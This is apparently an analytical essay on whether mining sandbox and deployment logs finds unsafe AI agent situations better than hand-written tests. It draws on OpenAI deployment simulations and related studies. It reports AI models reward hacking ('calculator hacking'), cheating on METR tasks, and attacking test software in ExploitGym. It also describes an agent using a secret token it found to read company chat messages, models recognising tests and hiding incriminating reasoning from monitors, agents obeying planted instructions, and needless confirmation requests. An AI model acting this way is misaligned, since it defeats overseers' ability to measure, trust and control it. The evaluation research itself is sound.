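A developer who can afford 100,000 sandbox runs, and the staff to study them, could spend the same money on people who write tests. Mining is the better choice only if it reveals dangerous situations that the test writers would have missed. The argument that it does has four premises:

- Coverage: the runs include situations that nobody thought to test.
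- Realism: the agent behaves in the runs as it would in real use.
- Detection: the audit of the log notices what went wrong.
- Value: what the audit notices is both new and dangerous.

Mining adds an unsafe situation to the known ones only if the log contains it, the agent behaves realistically in it, the audit finds it, and hand-built tests would have missed it. Suppose an agent has 100 unknown unsafe situations. The log contains 50 of them, the agent behaves realistically in 40 of those, and the audit finds 20. If hand-built tests would have exposed 12 of the 20, mining adds eight. More runs would help only a little, because the audit would still miss half of what they contain.

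### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest study that bears on these premises is also the source of the detectable-incidence threshold. Williams and colleagues simulate a model's release before it happens by replaying real conversations. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, keep each one unchanged up to and including a user message (the prefix), and have the new model write the next reply. They search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and use judges to count instances of 20 familiar kinds. After the release, they run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

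The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

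The best-known result compares two ways of predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its launch reviews, did so for seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because none of the models produced any extremist content on it and it therefore gave no prediction of direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

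Challenging Prompts, the set that did worse, consists of real messages to which earlier models had responded badly. The comparison is therefore between a random sample of real use and a sample chosen for its difficulty, and it included no invented tests. The Decoder, a news site, calls Challenging Prompts "standard tests", which makes the result look like a defeat for hand-built evaluation. The comparison also concerns how often known misbehaviour occurs, not how to discover unknown misbehaviour.

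For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. However, they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. The table shows the rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
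| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that every rate stays where it was with the previous model, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would. Its forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Under the scoring rule they had chosen, the poor forecast for untrue statements almost exactly cancelled out the excellent one for tool results.

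The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, coming closer than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change must be at least 1.5-fold wrong in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be.

OpenAI later used simulated coding work to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. The prediction appears in the GPT-5.6 system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests at release. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found an increase similar in size to the one it had predicted. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

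### What calculator hacking shows

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

As far as OpenAI knows, this was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour these releases introduced in ChatGPT. The retrospective audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1.

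One success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often an audit finds new behaviours. An audit that finds only 5% of them would still pass a single trial 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result only rules out a success rate below 5%. The researchers also knew what they were hoping to find. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The count would omit any new behaviour that both the simulation and the later monitoring missed.

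The forecast for GPT-5.4 is a further reason for caution. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, because it was also present when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 conversations would have contained only three or four cases at the predicted rate, well below the ten that the researchers assume are enough for their audit to notice a new type.

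### Coverage depends on where the tasks come from

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) provides better evidence for coverage. It applies the same method to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers held with older ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these replays about as often as it had with real users. Nobody had selected the conversations to provoke it, and they were more than a year older than the behaviour. Ordinary past requests can therefore trigger failures that no one has thought of yet.

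Replaying past requests can't reveal a failure that depends on something those requests lack. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The simulation also generates only the next reply, and an older model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. If an agent fails because of something it did three messages earlier, such as switching off a failing test, the replay will include the problem only if the older model did the same.

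New abilities leave a bigger gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence that fixed test suites leave gaps. But monitoring real work revealed these failures, and logs from earlier models could not have contained them because those models gave up sooner.

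When people write the tasks for a sandbox, its logs cover only those tasks and the ways agents respond to them. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three models on ten types of office task, such as finding lines in a long text file or querying a database. Scores had shown only how often each model failed. Roig found four recurring patterns in the logs: agents acted before checking what was there, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, were misled by irrelevant data, and broke down on long or complicated tasks.

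These tasks were hand-built, so reading the logs added to the evaluation instead of competing with it. However, some of what it added was there by design, because several tasks included irrelevant files or database tables to test whether the agent would be distracted.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. It can also increase during training. In one training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, it rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

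Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each complete conversation as real use or a test. Two monitors searched the original model's reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, and the other looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
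|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The simulation closely resembles real use on all three measures, while every group of traditional tests scored between 98.9% and 100% on the first measure. Some of the gap between those tests and the simulation is superficial, because the copy of GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

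Better writing might remove such clues. Ivanov reports hand-writing tests for scheming that were indistinguishable from real data. If others can do the same, carefully written tests can be as realistic as replayed conversations.

Awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on a forum summary by Williams and colleagues attributes this to models' tendency to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Errors and surprises are among the most likely triggers of failure, so awareness may be highest in the runs that matter most for finding those triggers.

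### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but replaying an agent's run also requires its tools, whose responses depend on files, servers and accounts that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage the developer wants to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI's staff had used, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

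- The original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary failure.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can execute commands.
- A database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

Another language model, the discriminator, then received the beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

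Fooling one discriminator is limited evidence, since the discriminator might overlook a subtle flaw that still affects the agent. Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding work with GPT-5.4 was a more direct check. Misbehaviour rates in the replays were close to those in the real runs, just about within the margin of error.

Newer models have made the task harder. As the discriminator, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for its own runs and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so the higher rate may be due more to Astra than to the simulation. But metagaming was almost equally common in simulated and real work.

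### Sandboxes without real conversations

Most of the agent logs discussed so far come from benchmarks and invented tasks, so OpenAI's favourable figures for realism may not apply to them. SWE-bench runs in a sandbox, and GPT-5.2 identified it as a test every time.

The WildChat results suggest how much forecasts worsen when the source conversations are less like current use. In Williams and colleagues' study, forecast rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Both sources contain real people's requests, but WildChat's are two to three years old, and about two-thirds of its sampled conversations have no more than two user messages.

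WildChat was close to useless for behaviour connected with agents' work. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six such categories, including false claims about tools and finished work, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the others. An invented sandbox may contain more tool use than WildChat, but its mix of tasks isn't drawn from real use, so there is even less reason to trust the rates it produces.

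Finding a weakness requires less evidence than forecasting how often it will cause failures, because a weakness is real even if nobody knows how often its trigger occurs. The tester only has to show that the trigger can occur in practice and that the agent was not responding to the artificial setting.

That setting does not always improve behaviour. OpenAI points out that a model may also act carelessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. A reasonable compromise is to build sandboxes from real work, for instance by copying a company's staging environment, replacing its credentials with harmless ones, and replaying last month's requests. The mix of tasks would then come from actual use rather than from anyone's imagination.

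### Whether the audit notices

OpenAI's researchers did not measure whether ten cases are enough for their audit to detect a new type of behaviour. Their comparison of forecast and actual rates cannot show whether the audit missed a type, because the same judges labelled both sets of conversations. If the judges always overlook a behaviour, its measured rate is zero before and after the release, and the forecast appears perfect.

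Sheahan measured how well judges find problems they haven't been told to look for. The test collection combined real conversations with ones where people deliberately provoked the models, and human experts rated the severity of the problems. GPT-5 found real problems more reliably than the older o3, and o3 did better than o1, so judges should improve as models do. But problems were much more common in this collection than in ordinary use, which makes false alarms less of a burden.

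Sheahan's judges could also use users' reactions. In one conversation, a user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the request was ambiguous and the program deleted entire rows. The judge recognised the mistake because the user later complained that all the data had gone. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model conduct in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Instead of relying on users' reactions, a sandbox tester can compare the files before and after the run.

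Another weakness is that OpenAI's judges rely on a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes avoid detection when told to.

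A clean log is therefore becoming harder to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, this could be a reason for more concern, because they may have learned to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with traditional testing before release, and developers would need deep access to internal systems to do so. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but concluded that these rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests.

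An agent may also recognize that a hand-built test is a test, but scoring the test doesn't always require a judge. If a tester plants a file that the agent must not delete, they can check afterwards whether the file still exists.

### New, or dangerous, or both

Calculator hacking was new but did little harm, while OpenAI's replays of coding work found dangerous actions of familiar kinds. For GPT-6 Astra, the company replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and had a monitor rate every run from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The monitor sorted the flagged actions into 11 categories that OpenAI already knew about.

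OpenAI's audit of the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT also found no new class of misbehaviour. So the published simulations have not yet produced a finding that is clearly both new and dangerous.

That may depend partly on what OpenAI counts. In one of the flagged runs, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret access token and used it to read messages in the company's chat system. Unauthorised use of a credential is a familiar behaviour, but SOTIF defines an unknown unsafe situation by its circumstances. A fault in a notification service with a readable token nearby may well be a situation that nobody had listed.

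Comparing the flagged runs with each other and with the other 54,000 could reveal such conditions. OpenAI's published figures group the flags only by behaviour and severity. With 34 cases, the comparison could find a condition shared by ten of them, but probably not a condition that accounts for only one flag.

### The best case for writing tests by hand

Hand-built tests can create severe situations that have not come up in past use. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the solution in the surrounding test software, which the agent had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

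At an attack rate of 55.4%, four runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. In the replays of ordinary coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol received a level 3 flag in 0.135% of tasks, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag requires about 2,200 runs, and the flagged misbehaviour may be of a quite different kind. If somebody has already thought of a danger, a test written for it needs far fewer runs to reveal it than replays of ordinary work do.

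Hand-built tests can also cover abilities that are only just emerging. To see how its agents would respond to messages from other agents, OpenAI built a simulated message board with notes that urged visitors to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. OpenAI could not have learned this from logs of agents that had always worked alone.

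Because the tasks in a hand-built evaluation stay fixed, a developer can change one thing and measure the effect. In simulated offices with email, project management and sales software, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of tasks without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 8.0% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Fixed tasks also keep scores comparable, which a developer needs in order to make passing a test a condition of using a model. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass certain alignment evaluations before staff can use them.

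Even a hand-built evaluation needs somebody to read the logs, because its scores can be misleading. METR uses fixed tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with cheating as successes, the estimate increased about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. Leaving those runs out made the estimate too uncertain to use, and METR concluded that none of its figures was a robust measurement. Anyone who had looked only at passes and failures would have reported the higher estimate.

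The ExploitGym test is also limited by its origin. OpenAI wrote it after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part. The test measures very well whether a known failure recurs, but OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in unusually hard exercises provide limited evidence about anything else.

### Automated auditing tools

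Some tools lie between the two approaches. Anthropic's Petri starts from a short description of a situation that a person wants to explore. A language model acting as the auditor plays the user, invents the tool responses and adapts to what the tested model does over many turns. A judge then scores the conversation for problems such as deception or undermining oversight. People choose the theme, as in a hand-built test, but the details vary from run to run, and the logs can be mined for circumstances that nobody specified.

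Petri and a test using WildChat prompts ranked models almost the same way, even though Petri looks for serious misbehaviour in unusual situations and WildChat consists largely of brief, everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

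The two measures may agree because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or badly judged refusals, which would make it a weaker measure of rare and serious failures than its design suggests. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Much of the agreement could also come simply from newer models doing better on both measures. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

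For discovering triggering conditions, the content of individual conversations matters more than a ranking. An auditor model can try thousands more variations than a human team would have time to write, but it bases them on what it predicts might go wrong. It would probably test an expired credential, but is less likely to test a storage bucket with "temp" in its name, which would come up in ordinary work without anyone having to think of it.

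Tools of this kind also find fewer unexpected failures if developers train against them. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts to plant instructions in outside content. To check whether models also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in a related set of tests from an attacker it had kept out of training.

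### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare log mining with hand-built evaluation on equal terms. OpenAI compared two samples of real conversations. The studies of Hodoscope and Insights Generator compared ways of reading the same logs. None of them gave test writers and log miners the same resources and counted what each group found.

Such an experiment would need failures that are known to exist. An independent group could train 60 hidden weaknesses into an agent, each with its own triggering condition. One might make the agent skip its checks when a bucket's name contains "temp", and another when the user and the storage tool use different date formats. One team would mine logs, a second would write tests, and a third could use an automated auditor. All would have the same budget, including computing and working hours, and none would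 know the triggering conditions.

Each team would submit the conditions it believed made agents fail. The organisers would test each condition by running new tasks with and without it, and would count different descriptions of the same weakness only once. They would also count wrong answers, since a team could otherwise submit every idea it had.

The choice of conditions could decide the result in advance. If all 60 occur in 1 task in 100, mining will do well. If they occur only in situations that past users never created, mining will find almost none, while a thoughtful test writer might guess several. The organisers should therefore include common, rare and previously absent conditions in equal numbers and report results for each group separately.

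Sixty conditions may still be too few. Suppose the miners alone find 15, the test writers alone find six, and both groups find another nine. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to six would still occur about 8% of the time. Teams also differ in skill, so each method would need several teams.

Planted weaknesses are limited to those somebody thought of. The teams should therefore also report failures that nobody planted, and the overlap between their lists would give a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. If mining finds 20 natural triggering conditions, the tests find ten, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 10 ÷ 4, or 50. Together the teams have found 26, which leaves an estimated 24. The formula assumes that the two methods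 find conditions independently. If both tend to find the easy ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
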